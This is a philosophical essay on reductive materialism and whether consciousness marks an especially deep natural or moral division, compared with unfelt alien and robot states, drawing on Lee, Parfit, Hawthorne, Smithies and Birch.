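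Lee also warns that arguing against reductionism from the significance of consciousness may beg the question. If we believe in that significance only because we imagine, from the inside, how different conscious beings are from unconscious ones, then reductionism itself gives us a reason to distrust the belief. This warning applies to Pautz, who takes the significance of consciousness as a starting point. But we can still give his premise some weight, just as police can give some weight to a suspect's alibi if they have no independent reason to think he is guilty, even though the alibi would be worthless if he were. Pautz's argument could therefore persuade someone undecided about reductive materialism, though a convinced reductionist has a principled way to resist it.

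### Johnston and Parfit on method

Mark Johnston drew much the same distinction when he disagreed with Parfit about teletransportation and personal identity (Kowalczyk 2022, *Johnston versus Johnston*). A machine destroys a man called Derek, and his replica on Mars seems to have all of his memories and intentions. The replica is psychologically continuous with Derek, but the continuity has an abnormal cause, because it came from a scanner rather than from a brain that kept existing.

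Parfit thought the abnormal cause didn't matter because, considered by itself, it seems unimportant whether a brain or a scanner carries the memories forward. He concluded that if Derek's survival depends on the cause, survival is not what matters. Johnston called this an "argument from below" and proposed to argue from above instead. On his view, a lasting brain is unimportant in itself but has "great derivative significance", because without one Derek would no longer exist.

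Kowalczyk objects that anyone who is sure that survival matters can run Parfit's argument in reverse and conclude that the cause matters. To prevent this, Parfit would need a better reason to think that the cause is unimportant than the fact that it seems unimportant when we ignore its connection with survival. Kowalczyk makes this objection without claiming that Johnston was right about Derek.

Kowalczyk adds that we seem ready to argue from above about pain. Suppose pain turns out to be the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. A-delta fibres are similar but slightly thicker, because they have an insulating layer of myelin. Nobody thinks this insulation matters in itself, but Kowalczyk thinks we would conclude that the difference mattered if only the uninsulated fibres produced pain. This is plausible for humans, in whom the two types of fibre do different jobs. It is much less obvious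 for an animal whose insulated fibres do everything that C-fibres do in us, which is the kind of case deflationary pluralism is about.

Kowalczyk also argues that arguments from below can't always succeed unless nothing matters at all. Almost everything that matters is large and consists of small things that don't seem to matter. A friendship, for example, depends on countless movements of molecules, none of which seems important. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges a thing by its ingredients, one at a time. Lee's observer can avoid it because she considers a property's whole definition and the setting in which it occurs, so she can see that unimportant events form an important pattern. But she has to be able to recognise importance in a pattern. We can see roughly how she would do this for descriptive significance, since she could ask what the pattern explains. It is harder to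 know what she would look for to tell whether the pattern is bad for someone.

Parfit's reductionism also differs from Lee's in a way that affects the choice of method. Parfit distinguished a person from the body and experiences that make her up, just as he distinguished a bronze statue from the lump of bronze that survives if we melt the statue. An art lover could therefore treasure the statue and care nothing for the lump. But a reductive materialist who says that consciousness *is* P has to change one of her opinions if she thinks highly of consciousness and little of P.

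Johnston later used an argument like the one he had criticised. Many philosophers believe that a person extends through time and has different parts at different times, as a road has different parts in different places. If so, each of us contains many shorter-lived beings, which Johnston calls *personites*. One of yours might consist of all your parts up to midnight tonight. It differs from a complete person only in that later parts follow it. Johnston argues that this difference doesn't matter, so personites have the same moral status as people. But then, if you promised to meet a friend on the far side of a lake, you would also be promising this to many personites that will no longer exist by the time your friend gets there. He concludes that something is wrong with the theory that people have different parts at different times.

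Kowalczyk replies to the later Johnston as the earlier Johnston replied to Parfit, by saying that perhaps the difference does matter, because it is the difference between being a person and not being one. A top-down reductionist could reply in the same way to Pautz's argument about near neighbours, by saying that the tiny difference between consciousness and its nearest neighbour matters enormously, because it is the difference between being conscious and not. Pautz's small difference principle is meant to rule out this reply.

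### Pullman's dust

Lee considers an example that seems to favour the top-down method. In Philip Pullman's trilogy *His Dark Materials*, a golden dust is in some sense the basis of consciousness. Pullman has something like self-consciousness in mind, but we can imagine that the dust is the basis of phenomenal consciousness. The heroine, Lyra, discovers that the dust is escaping from the world and struggles to save it. It would be perverse of her to think that there is no reason to care about consciousness if it is only a matter of some dust.

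Lee replies that it is hard to imagine the dust being consciousness. We naturally imagine that it *causes* consciousness, which suggests that property dualism is true in Lyra's world. Consciousness would then be a fundamental property, so even someone using the bottom-up method would judge it highly significant. The dust would matter because it produces consciousness. On this reading, the example has nothing to do with reductive materialism.

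This reply deals with the story as most readers would imagine it. But a defender of the top-down method can stipulate that the dust is consciousness, and Lee can't dismiss the new story on the grounds that it is hard to imagine. It is just as hard to imagine how neurons firing in step could be consciousness, and reductive materialists don't regard that as an objection.

A better reply is that a pluralist would help Lyra, because if the dust escapes, the people of her world will lose their consciousness and get nothing in its place. Pluralists disagree with common sense about a different world, whose people never had dust but have always had something else that plays the same role. Lyra's quest doesn't show whether those people are worse off.

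### Truth and truth*

Lee discusses a more general problem that Hawthorne (2007) raises in *Craziness and metasemantics*. On some theories, truth is a complex relation between sentences or thoughts and the world. If we change a small detail in the definition of that relation, we get a slightly different property, truth*. Most true sentences are also true*, but so are a few false ones.

Suppose "My hair is on fire" is one of those few sentences, so that it is false but true*. I care whether it is true but not whether it is true*, because it could be true* when my hair isn't on fire. Yet someone who only compared the two definitions might find no important difference between them. Hawthorne concludes that we have to judge the significance of truth from the top down, as people who already use the concept. He thinks the same applies to related concepts such as belief and knowledge, and Lee expects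 that he might extend the argument to consciousness.

Lee says a full answer would require a detailed look at each concept, but in general he finds it hard to see how the bottom-up method could be wrong if a property's significance depends on its definition and setting. He also finds it hard to see how insight from the inside is supposed to work. This reply doesn't really answer Hawthorne, whose example is meant to make us doubt that an observer can judge a property's significance from its definition. Lee restates the principle but doesn't explain why truth matters more than truth*.

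However, the observer could probably explain why truth matters more than truth* in human life. She can see that people who believe their hair is on fire pour water over their heads, and that this helps only if the belief is true. People who acted on beliefs that were only true* would sometimes do this needlessly. So she can find a reason to regard truth as more important without sharing our concepts. If truth* differed from truth only in cases that could never affect anyone, she might find no such reason, but then it would be less absurd to say that the two matter equally.

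Even without this explanation, the example is weak evidence about aliens. Truth and truth* are both properties of the same person's beliefs, just as Pautz's two tracking relations both involve one state of Mary's brain. Hawthorne's case may show that one property can matter far more than a closely related one within the same life. A pluralist about alien realisations can accept this, because consciousness could still be only locally outstanding.

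### Evidence the observer may lack

Questions about value are harder for the observer, because experience seems to be a source of evidence and she has no experiences. Pautz imagines that Mary leaves a black-and-white room and at once hallucinates a purple oval between a blue sphere and a green cube. Although no coloured object is in front of her, she can now know what blue is like, and that it is more like purple than like green. If even a hallucination can give someone knowledge of colours, perhaps pain can give someone knowledge of how bad it is. A scientist who had never felt pain would then lack evidence of its badness that any child has.

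A reductive materialist can accept this objection. Tully and Cicero were the same man, but a student might have excellent evidence that Cicero was a great speaker and no evidence that Tully was. In the same way, a person in pain might have excellent evidence that *this feeling* is bad, while an observer who knows the same state as a pattern of neural firing has no evidence that *the firing* is bad. Even if the significance of pain depends entirely on its definition, as Lee's argument requires, it doesn't follow that the person who knows the definition is the better judge.

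Lee could repeat that nobody has explained how insight from the inside works, and Kammerer's doubts about introspection would support him. But people knew that pain was bad before anyone had a theory of how they knew it, so the lack of a theory is not a strong reason to deny that they know it.

The observer could also ask people about their pain, much as a deaf historian can find out which symphonies moved audiences to tears. But aliens who share our folk profile will also beg for relief and insist that their pain-like states are terrible. If we told her to believe only the humans, because only humans feel anything, we would be assuming that feeling makes the difference, which is what she is trying to find out.

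The observer may underrate human pain because she has never felt it, but that doesn't make us better judges of the alien, since no human has ever been in its unfelt state. So neither she nor we are clearly in a good position to compare the moral significance of the two states.

In his review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Phillips suggests another way an outsider might miss something. He wonders whether consciousness could resemble being witty, garish or virtuous, which are real properties but not scientific kinds. Someone who doubts that information processing explains why a remark is witty won't find neurotransmitters a better explanation. If consciousness is like wit, an observer who has only a scientific theory of the brain may be a poor judge of why it matters. But almost nobody thinks the line between witty and dull remarks is the most important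 in nature, so anyone who defends the importance of consciousness this way would have to give up Strawson's claim that no theoretical line is more important.

### Could naturalness be hidden from the observer?

The observer's lack of experience matters less for descriptive significance, because someone can judge how deep a division a property marks without having that property. A chemist, for example, can know that gold marks a deeper division than jade. But Lee thinks the observer could still go wrong, because how natural a complex property is might be a further fact about it, one that she couldn't work out from its definition and the other physical facts.

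Lee distinguishes two ways this could happen. The naturalness of complex properties could be a basic feature of the world, in addition to all the physical facts. Or the physical facts could settle how natural each property is, but our concept of naturalness might not let anyone work this out from those facts. This second possibility would be like the explanatory gap many materialists accept for consciousness.

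He gives several reasons to reject the idea that the naturalness of complex properties is basic. The idea fits badly with the spirit of reductive materialism. It would probably also imply that there is a perfectly precise fact about whether being a labrador is more natural than being a rhododendron, which is hard to believe. And if an observer who knows all the physical facts can't tell how natural a property is, it's unclear why we should think we can. This last point is the most damaging to common sense, because if the special naturalness of consciousness were hidden from the observer, it would be hidden from us too, unless having experiences somehow revealed it.

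Lewis proposed a measure that the observer could easily use, on which a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of the fundamental physical properties. But many properties that seem natural have enormously long or even infinite definitions, while some bizarre ones have shorter definitions. Hawthorne sees this as a reason to treat naturalness as basic after all. One could also say that only fundamental properties are natural and that no complex property is more natural than any other. Then neither being conscious nor being a tree would mark a deep division in nature. Lee assumes that this view is wrong. He proposes instead that the naturalness of a complex property consists in how much it causally explains, which he thinks the observer could work out from the physical facts.

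## Whether consciousness stands out in causal explanation

If a complex property is more natural the more it causally explains, we can test whether consciousness marks an unusually deep division in nature by asking how much it explains. Pain explains a good deal about a burned human, but the burned alien's unfelt state seems to explain just as much about the alien, so Lee thinks it plausible that the two properties are about equally natural. His argument depends on a view of what naturalness is, which philosophers disagree about.

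### Electrons, bananas and fish

Two electrons are more alike than an electron and a banana. Philosophers who believe in naturalness think this is true regardless of anyone's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* compares being electrically charged with being both electrically charged and not part of a fish. The first property is more natural, and would have been even if intelligent life had never existed. Sider adds that a description of the world in contrived terms like the second could be true and still fail to match the world's structure.

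Sceptics, many of them following Nelson Goodman, reply that charge simply interests us more than charge outside fish. Lee rejects this nihilism about descriptive significance, which implies that, apart from human concerns, a random collection of objects is as good a grouping as any other.

A reductive materialist denies that consciousness is fundamental, so she has to compare it with other complex properties, such as being gold or being a tree. There are three main views about how to do this.

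Gómez Sánchez, in *Naturalness by Law*, states Lewis's measure, the length of a property's definition, as a formula:

naturalness of *F* = 1 ÷ (complexity of the simplest definition of *F* in fundamental terms)

Being gold scores better than being jade on this measure, because a definition of jade has to describe two different minerals joined by "or". Deflationary pluralists would also win easily on this measure, since the definition of the alien's mechanism might well be about as long as the definition of ours.

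But the measure gives the wrong results for properties that different creatures have in different ways. Suppose that humans, chickens and octopuses are in different physical states when they are in pain, so that the definition of pain is a list: D₁ or D₂ or … or Dₙ. Crossing a few states off the list makes the definition shorter, so the new property is more natural than pain by Lewis's measure. Yet the new property is only pain with some arbitrary exceptions. Gómez Sánchez shows that a functional definition has the same problem, because we can shorten it by leaving out one of pain's causes and one of its effects.

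Jonathan Schaffer holds instead that degrees of naturalness are basic. On this view, being gold is more natural than being jade, and no deeper fact explains why. Consciousness could then be far more natural than a property with almost the same definition.

On the remaining view, complex properties don't differ in naturalness, so being a tree is no more natural than being either a tree or a teaspoon. Lee calls this view high-level nihilism and assumes it is wrong.

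### Lee's argument in five steps

Lee's alternative to these views is an argument about what kind of thing naturalness could be:

1. If naturalness is ever a basic feature of the world, it is all-or-nothing and belongs only to fundamental properties.
2. Complex properties are natural to different degrees, but only because of more basic facts.
3. The best account of these degrees is that a complex property is natural to the extent that it is important in causal explanation.
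4. An outside observer who knew the physical facts could work out how important each property is in this way.
5. The observer would not find consciousness more important than other consciousness-like properties.

The first step conflicts with Schaffer's view, to which Lee has four objections. Three are his reasons for denying that naturalness could be hidden from an outside observer: basic facts about the naturalness of complex properties would go against the spirit of reductive materialism, would be as hidden from us as from the observer, and would be implausibly precise. Lee thinks the naturalness of complex properties is somewhat vague, and there may be several equally good ways to make it precise.

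Gómez Sánchez argues against such basic facts using Sider's principle that no fundamental truth involves a non-fundamental property. Green isn't a fundamental property, so the truth that green is natural can't be fundamental. For a reductive materialist, consciousness isn't a fundamental property either, so the truth that consciousness is natural can't be fundamental.

Lee adds that such facts would create another problem for science. Scientists already face the problem that the same observations can fit several theories about unobservable things. If Schaffer is right, they also face the reverse problem, because someone with a complete and correct physics still wouldn't know which larger patterns in the world were the natural ones.

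Lee's remaining objection is about causation. Natural properties are supposed to be the ones that work well in causal explanations, and the causal patterns among trees and people surely depend on what happens at the fundamental level. If the naturalness of complex properties didn't also depend on what happens at that level, we would have to say either that naturalness has little to do with explanation or that the causal patterns are fundamental too.

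Gómez Sánchez adds her own objection. The structure of water molecules, two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom, explains why they are all alike. If it were also a basic fact that being a water molecule is natural, we would have a second, completely separate explanation of why they are alike.

Together, these objections give a reductive materialist good reason to accept the first step. The third step is less secure. Even if natural properties always explain things well, being natural might not be the same as explaining things well. Lee identifies the two because explanation is our main way of telling which complex properties are natural, but he admits that nobody knows how to define naturalness in causal terms.

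Gómez Sánchez's own theory is close to what he needs. She proposes that a property is natural if and only if it figures in a law of nature, and she counts very many statements as laws. "Spinach is iron-rich" is one, because it lets us predict what will happen to people who eat more spinach. The laws are the statements in the best summary of the world, which has to be accurate, informative and simple. Lewis saw that someone could invent a word "F" that applies to everything in the actual world and to nothing in any other possible world, and that the summary "Everything is F" would then be both short and extremely informative. To rule this out, Gómez Sánchez penalises summaries that use words with complicated definitions. She chooses the best summary in several rounds, and the laws from one round can help to define words for the next. Pain can therefore enter in a later round through its place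 in simpler laws, even though its definition in terms of particles might be endless.

She suggests that the winning summary might fill a library. It would presumably have room for laws about pain as common sense describes it, about short-term memory and about neurons. A pluralist about levels would welcome this. But the theory, as Gómez Sánchez defines it, only divides properties into those that figure in laws and those that don't, so we can't use it to determine whether one of these properties is much more natural than the others.

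### A hot pan at three levels

Lee supports the fifth step with a common view about psychology, which he finds in Block's work among others. Psychologists explain a capacity by dividing it into simpler ones and describing how those work together. Their descriptions can be more or less detailed, and two creatures are psychologically similar at a given level of detail if the same description at that level is true of both.

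For example, a woman who is repeating a phone number to herself picks up a hot pan. Her hand jerks away before she feels anything, because a reflex in the spinal cord starts the movement. Pain can't explain the jerk, but it can explain why she then holds her hand under the cold tap, forgets the number and uses a cloth the next time.

The common-sense explanation is that the burn caused a state that made her want relief and made her wary of hot pans. This explains why she used the tap and the cloth. It also applies to almost anyone who has burned a hand, and to Commander Data. Common sense includes the idea that pain is distracting, but it doesn't explain why she forgot the number she was repeating yet can still recite her own.

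A psychologist can explain this. The new number was only in a small short-term store, which the burn took over, while her own number was safe in long-term memory. This description applies to fewer beings, because a creature could nurse its burns and avoid hot pans without such a store.

A physiologist can explain still more. The woman felt a sharp pain and then, about a second later, a dull burning one, because some nerve fibres in her hand carry signals much faster than others. An injection that blocked both kinds of fibre would have stopped both pains. But this explanation applies only to creatures with nerves like hers, and it is so detailed that we could easily miss what she has in common with Data when he reaches for a cloth.

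As we add detail to an explanation, we explain more about each case but cover fewer cases. Lee doubts that there is any fact about how much generality a given amount of detail is worth. Even if there were, he doubts that one level of detail would be far better than the others. He gives this as his main reason, without looking closely at human psychology, to doubt that consciousness is outstandingly explanatory. He concedes that his remarks on the subject are much too brief.

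However, if there is no fact about how to weigh generality against detail, then consciousness is neither more significant than properties at other levels nor equally significant. A being is quasi-conscious only if it has something *as* significant as consciousness, so Lee needs to show that the levels are at least roughly equal.

### The same pan on another planet

Comparing ourselves with an alien avoids this difficulty, because we can compare explanations at the same level. Suppose the alien has channels of fluid where we have nerves. When it touches a hot pan, the pressure in one channel rises, and valves in a central chamber shut down whatever else it was doing. It cools its limb, loses track of a number it was holding in mind and uses a cloth the next time.

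The common-sense explanation of the cloth is the same for the alien as for the woman. So is the psychological explanation of the lost number, if the alien also has a small short-term store. Only the third explanation differs. Pressure and valves explain why a clamp on the channel stops the alien's pain-like state, and perhaps why the alien reacts slowly in cold weather, when the fluid is thicker. They seem to explain about as much about the alien's life as nerve fibres do about the woman's. Lee thinks it implausible that inner states would matter much less to the alien's behaviour than to ours.

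This holds on both views of what consciousness is that Block (2001) distinguishes in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*. Functionalists identify consciousness with a role, while those he calls physicalists identify it with whatever biological state performs that role. If the functionalists are right and the alien has a state that performs the role, the alien is conscious, and we have no unconscious being to compare ourselves with. If the physicalists are right, the alien lacks consciousness but has another state that performs the same role.

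Neurons explain the behaviour of countless animals on Earth, whereas the alien's valves may explain the behaviour of only one species. But if this made consciousness more natural than the alien's property, the aliens could make their property more natural by having more children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who believe in naturalness think that if one property is more natural than another, this is necessarily so, and they could hardly let it depend on how many creatures have each property.

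### Important for explaining what?

Lee leaves one serious problem open. A property is always important for explaining something in particular. The common-sense state explains the cloth, the short-term store explains the lost number, and the nerve fibres explain the two pains. One of these properties could be more important overall only if some of the things they explain were more worth explaining than others, and it is hard to see what could make that an objective fact. Saying that the cloth is more worth explaining because it explains other things only raises the question of whether those are worth explaining.

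Others accept some of this relativity. The philosopher Matthew Haug argues that, in the debate between reductive and non-reductive physicalists, the relevant kind of naturalness is always relative to some scientific discipline. Gómez Sánchez allows that naturalness may matter to us partly because we are agents with certain goals and limits. She accepts that her notion may therefore be parochial.

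The common-sense view would still fail if properties were important only relative to a question. Consciousness couldn't then mark the deepest division in nature, although it might be the most important property for the questions people care about. Relativity doesn't help Lee either, because he acknowledges that the problem, if real, threatens to bring back high-level nihilism, which he rejects. Consciousness would then be as natural as the alien's state, but only because neither would be more natural than being a tree or a teaspoon.

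Lee could make a more modest claim. In the fifth step he asks how much consciousness explains about a creature's behaviour and about how it forms beliefs and desires. If we hold those questions fixed, we can still compare the woman with the alien, and their states explain about the same amount. So we can't rank the woman's state higher by pointing to what it explains in her life. This doesn't show that the two states are equally important from the point of view of the universe, since Lee notes that behaviour itself may not be important from there.

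### Could science find a property that stands out?

Lee's argument about levels is very abstract, and research might overturn it. Someone in 1900 could have said that heredity can be described at many levels and that none was likely to stand out. Yet DNA turned out to explain a great deal about inheritance, disease and evolution. Neuroscientists might similarly discover one process that explains far more about the mind than anything else in the brain.

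In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block describes a method that starts with people who are completely sure that they are having an experience, and whom we have no reason to doubt. Researchers would find the natural kinds of brain activity behind those experiences, then check for the same kinds in harder cases, such as the specialised systems that process information without reporting it to the rest of the mind. The method assumes that there are natural kinds to find. Lee gives a reason to doubt that one will stand out, but he can't rule one out in advance, and he agrees that a satisfactory answer would require a full account of what happens in the brain during experience.

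A discovery of this sort would refute pluralism about levels but barely weaken pluralism about alien realisations. If biologists found life on another planet that passed on its traits through a molecule other than DNA, they would say that this molecule did for it what DNA does for us, not that it lacked something deep. Consciousness could likewise stand out in human brains as much as DNA does in human cells and still have equals elsewhere.

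### A significance that isn't causal

Lee also questions whether his argument is about the right kind of significance. When he thinks of consciousness as special, he says, he isn't thinking of its role in causal explanation. It might have the significance he has in mind even if it had no effects at all. So it isn't clear that the fifth step contradicts common sense.

He seems right about what people have in mind. Schwitzgebel writes in *AI Mimics and AI Children* that one property "blazes out" when we think about examples of experience, although we can't yet specify its exact functional role. Strawson also thought the difference between beings that have experience and those that don't was supremely important, although biologists can ignore it. Neither would be troubled to learn that an alien's valves explain as much as our neurons do.

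Lee replies that defenders of common sense may have no better option. Dualists can say that consciousness is natural because it is fundamental, whether or not it has any effects. Reductive materialists deny that it is fundamental. If Lee is right that a complex property's naturalness depends on what it explains, they can defend the special naturalness of consciousness only by showing that it explains more than rival properties do.

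But they could look for another account of naturalness. Dorr and Hawthorne's guide *Natural Properties* (2011) lists several roles that philosophers have given to natural properties. For instance, such properties figure in the laws and make the things that have them similar. It isn't obvious that the same properties fill both roles equally well. A materialist could say that experiences are deeply alike in a way that unfelt states are not, even if this likeness explains no more than the alien's valves do. She would then have to say what the likeness consists in. Since she believes that experience is a complex physical property, the likeness must be physical too, and the observer should be able to find it and compare it with the likeness among the alien's states.

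Another possibility is that consciousness has a special place in explaining why it is *reasonable* for people to believe and act as they do. Whether this is so depends on how experience contributes to knowledge.

### What brain research could show

Some findings would support the fifth step. If one mechanism produced reports of pain, another stored the memory of it and a third produced the wish for relief, and each could work without the others, no single property would explain most of what we attribute to pain. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine, whom Phillips mentions in his review, argues that scientists should abandon the concept of consciousness. If scientists found they could explain more without it, this would be good evidence that consciousness doesn't stand out.

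The step would also gain support if much of our behaviour turned out not to depend on experience. Phillips discusses a patient, DF, who can see colours but cannot consciously see how a line or slot is tilted. She did little better than chance when researchers asked her to judge the tilt of a slot at a distance, but almost as well as people with normal sight when they asked her to post a card through it. Many theorists conclude that a stream of visual processing guides our movements without our awareness. If so, conscious vision explains less about how we use our hands than we tend to suppose.

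Phillips is not convinced, because DF may simply keep the edges of the card away from the edges of the slot, in which case her brain need not represent the tilt. In one experiment, some people with normal sight used this strategy and still moved quickly and smoothly. That doesn't show that DF uses it, but it makes her success uncertain evidence for unconscious perception of tilt.

Researchers could challenge the fifth step if they found a single process behind report, memory, flexible learning and the urge to escape from pain, so that all of these disappeared together when the process stopped. The challenge would be stronger if the same process were behind them in many species, and if neither broader nor more detailed descriptions of the brain added much to the explanation. But the process would also have to be consciousness itself, and it might instead be whatever makes information available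 for reasoning and speech. Block mainly asks in his paper how scientists can tell the two apart.

None of these findings would show that the alien's state is less important than ours. For that, we would need to learn that only neurons, or something very like them, could play the same causal role. Seth's doubts about silicon neurons point in this direction, but he argues only that it would be hard to copy in detail what neurons do. The alien needs only some way of combining information, holding on to a little of it and acting on the result, and engineers already build machines that do much of this without neurons.

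## Whether equal significance extends to knowledge and moral standing

If the burned alien's fluid channels explain as much about its life as neurons explain about ours, its inner states are as natural as human pain and sight. It doesn't follow that the alien knows anything, or that anyone should care about its burn. Lee briefly discusses knowledge and deliberately leaves morality aside.

### Acting for a reason

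If a woman runs for a bus, a physiologist can explain how her legs moved. Her friends would more likely say that she thought the bus was about to leave and didn't want to miss it. Their explanation gives her reason for running and also shows that running was sensible.

Lee considers an objection to his own view based on explanations of this kind. If only conscious beings can act for reasons, then a distinctive kind of explanation requires consciousness, and the alien's valves can't substitute for consciousness in it. This would be true even if no level of description is special when we explain bodily movements.

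The objection depends on what we learn when we find out what someone believes. On one account, we learn only what her inner states tend to cause. Consciousness would then have no special place, because scientists already describe unconscious parts of the brain this way, as when they say that the balance system registers the body as leaning to the left. On the other account, her beliefs also show that what she did was reasonable. Lee thinks this account serves the objection better, since nobody calls the balance system reasonable or accuses it of jumping to conclusions, perhaps because it isn't conscious.

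### Smithies on belief and rationality

In *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, Smithies (2012) defends a strong version of this idea. He rejects as incoherent the idea of a *cognitive zombie*, a creature that believes and reasons but has no experience. Block would disagree, since he thinks Commander Data has beliefs whether or not Data has experience.

He distinguishes belief from judgement. A judgement is a conscious episode in which something seems true to a person. A belief is a standing state that disposes her to make such judgements. A man can believe that Lima is the capital of Peru while he is asleep, because he will consciously judge that it is if someone asks him in the morning. The alien never consciously judges anything, so on this analysis it has no beliefs, however well it finds its way about.

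Functionalists about belief give more weight to behaviour. Smithies asks why they should, given that beliefs affect our conscious thoughts as well as our movements. He borrows Strawson's example of the Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather but incapable of any behaviour. If this example makes sense, a creature can have beliefs without any disposition to act on them.

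A case from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke is harder for Smithies. An academic on a hiring committee sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones, but her votes consistently favor domestic degrees. Many people would say that she really believes foreign degrees are worse. Smithies replies that she may have inconsistent beliefs, one of which she reveals only in other company. But if she would never judge that foreign degrees are worse, he argues, then she doesn't believe it, and her fault is failing to act on what she does believe.

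Smithies recognises that this could easily become a dispute about the word "belief". In ordinary people, the disposition to judge and the disposition to act usually go together, and our concept may not settle what to say about a creature that has only one of them. A pluralist could even accept Smithies's use of the word and say that the alien has quasi-beliefs. But Smithies rests his case on a connection between consciousness and rationality. If he is right about it, the alien's belief-like states can't be reasonable or unreasonable, and they are not as significant as beliefs.

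### Could the alien's beliefs be justified?

When the alien faces a blue cup, light from the cup affects its sense organs, and it enters a state that leads it to reach for the cup when it wants a drink. If the alien is *epistemically quasi-conscious*, it has as much justification for believing that the cup is there as a human who sees one.

Lee points out that the alien could be right about cups as often as we are. According to *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs, so a reliabilist should accept that the alien's belief is justified. Many philosophers reject reliabilism because they think a justified belief must also fit properly with a person's other mental states. But the alien can meet this requirement too, since it can compare the cup with what it remembers of the table, and change its mind if it learns that someone has set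 up a mirror. To deny that its belief is justified, an opponent has to insist that justification requires experience itself.

Smithies would readily insist on this, so Lee's reply doesn't refute him. But it does make his position look harder to defend, because he can't explain the alien's failure by pointing to anything the alien gets wrong.

Lee also suspects that people confuse a local truth about humans with a global one about all perceivers. If a woman stopped consciously seeing the cup, she would probably lose her justification for believing it was there. But when humans lose a visual experience, they usually also lose most of their access to the information. Even people with blindsight, who retain some access, mostly have to guess. This is how perception works in humans, and a creature that has always perceived in some other way may not need experience to perceive.

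Lee's last reply starts from the ordinary view that conscious contact with the world gives us knowledge because it is a completely different kind of thing from a zombie's contact. If there is no deep natural difference between the two, Lee argues, we have less reason to believe in a deep difference in knowledge.

In *Book Symposium*, Thomas Raleigh raises a related problem for Smithies's later book on the subject. Smithies accepts that there are unconscious mental representations because the best current science relies on them, and Raleigh wonders whether the same reasoning would support attributing rationality or justification to zombies. If scientists studying the alien could explain its success only by saying that it weighed evidence well, that would be a reason to think it did.

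On balance, the case for epistemic quasi-consciousness is fairly good. The role of justification seems to be to connect beliefs with evidence and, usually, with the truth, and the alien's states can do both.

### Whether zombies know less than we do

If an unconscious being can know as much as we do, materialists have a new answer to one of Chalmers's arguments. Many materialists accept that there is an explanatory gap between the brain and experience, but they attribute it to the special concepts we use when we think about our own experiences. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers argues that this can't work. He presents the materialist with a dilemma about whichever features of the concepts are supposed to explain the gap:

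- If we can't explain these features in physical terms, the materialist has only exchanged one mystery for another.
- If we can, then a zombie that was physically just like us would have them too. But the zombie would not share our epistemic situation, since we know that we have experiences and it knows nothing of the kind. So the features don't explain our situation.

Many materialists accept that we can coherently conceive of such a zombie. That is enough for Chalmers's purposes, so he doesn't have to show that one is possible.

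Lee objects to the second half of the dilemma. The dilemma works only if the zombie we imagine is epistemically worse off than we are, and Chalmers admits he is assuming this. If some zombies are epistemically quasi-conscious, the assumption may be false. In *Leaving the Dream Behind* (2023), Murillo-Lara also argues that Chalmers is wrong about why zombies can't share our epistemic situation.

A zombie could be as well off as we are when it says "I am conscious". If the word means what it does when we use it, the zombie is mistaken. But the zombie learned to apply the word to its own inner states, and a pluralist could say that the word refers to those. The zombie would then be saying something true about itself, and it might be just as puzzled as we are about how its brain could produce the state it was talking about.

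Chalmers has tried to deal with this problem, and Lee says only that the matter needs more discussion. A dualist will also find the reply unconvincing, since he thinks we are acquainted with something special and the zombie isn't. But the materialist is only defending her view. If nobody has ruled out epistemic quasi-consciousness, Chalmers can't assume that the zombie knows less.

### A robot with a pain-like state

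Lee thinks people care less about a zombie's "pain" because they take it to be nothing like real pain. We can test this by imagining a case where the two are alike in every respect that a reductive materialist could reasonably think important.

Suppose a robot carries boxes in a warehouse. When one of its joints overheats, it enters a state that interrupts its work and makes it hold the arm still. It worries about the joint, asks for help and avoids the hot corner of the building from then on. It will give up part of its charging time to have an engineer switch the state off, although this doesn't repair the joint. The robot feels nothing. A man in the same warehouse has burned his arm, and the engineer has time to bring him a painkiller or switch off the robot's state, but not both.

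Almost everyone would help the man. If they do so for the reason Lee suggests, a pluralist can argue as follows:

1. The robot's state matters less than the man's pain only if it is a very different kind of thing.
2. The robot's state is not a very different kind of thing.
3. Therefore, it does not matter less.

The second step does not follow from the claim that the two states are equally natural, because two properties can mark equally deep divisions in nature and still differ in ways that matter a great deal. Oxygen and nitrogen, for example, are about equally natural, but a diver breathing pure nitrogen will suffocate. So even if Lee's argument about causal explanation succeeds, a being could be descriptively quasi-conscious without being morally quasi-conscious.

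A pluralist therefore has to compare the man's pain with the robot's state directly. By stipulation, the two have similar causes and effects, but they differ in material and in the details of their mechanism. If reductive materialism is true, the man's pain has no further ingredient that the robot's state lacks, so anyone who thinks the pain matters more must say that a difference in material or mechanism makes it matter more. This isn't absurd, but it is much less natural than saying that the pain matters more because it is wholly unlike anything in the robot.

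The first step is also open to doubt. Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, suggests that the special importance of felt interests may have no deeper explanation. If that is right, the man's pain matters more because he feels it, however similar the robot's state is in other ways. Lee thinks this would depart from how people normally think. A reductive materialist who accepts Birch's suggestion must also accept that a small physical difference could have very large moral consequences, for example if a slightly different pattern of neural firing didn't count as feeling.

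Birch gives a reason to think the robot lacks something. A *reinforcement learning* algorithm, which learns from numerical rewards, represents some outcomes as better than others, yet intuitively its interests don't matter. Humans also seem to respond to value unconsciously. Birch cites experiments by Pessiglione and colleagues in which larger sums of money motivated people more than smaller ones, even when the amounts appeared too briefly for them to see consciously. For Birch, what matters is whether the creature feels any of these differences in value.

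These examples show that representing value is probably not enough for moral standing. They are weaker evidence about the warehouse robot, because a briefly displayed sum of money doesn't disrupt a person's plans, worry her for days or lead her to make sacrifices for relief. People may dismiss these states because the states have so little effect, not only because nobody feels them.

If there is no deep natural difference, we lose one common reason for thinking that the robot's state matters less, but it doesn't follow that the state matters equally. The argument about knowledge was stronger because we could say what justified beliefs do and check whether the alien's states do it. We can't check in the same way whether something is bad for the robot. Kammerer, Levy and Mogensen question the moral role of consciousness on other grounds, but none of them shows that an unfelt burn is as bad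 as a felt one.

### Birch on indeterminate moral status

Birch's main argument concerns a materialist who keeps the common-sense view of why consciousness matters. He starts from what he calls the *higher priority principle*: if a being consciously registers what is good or bad for it, its interests deserve higher priority than those of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious. The principle leaves open whether the unconscious being matters a little or not at all.

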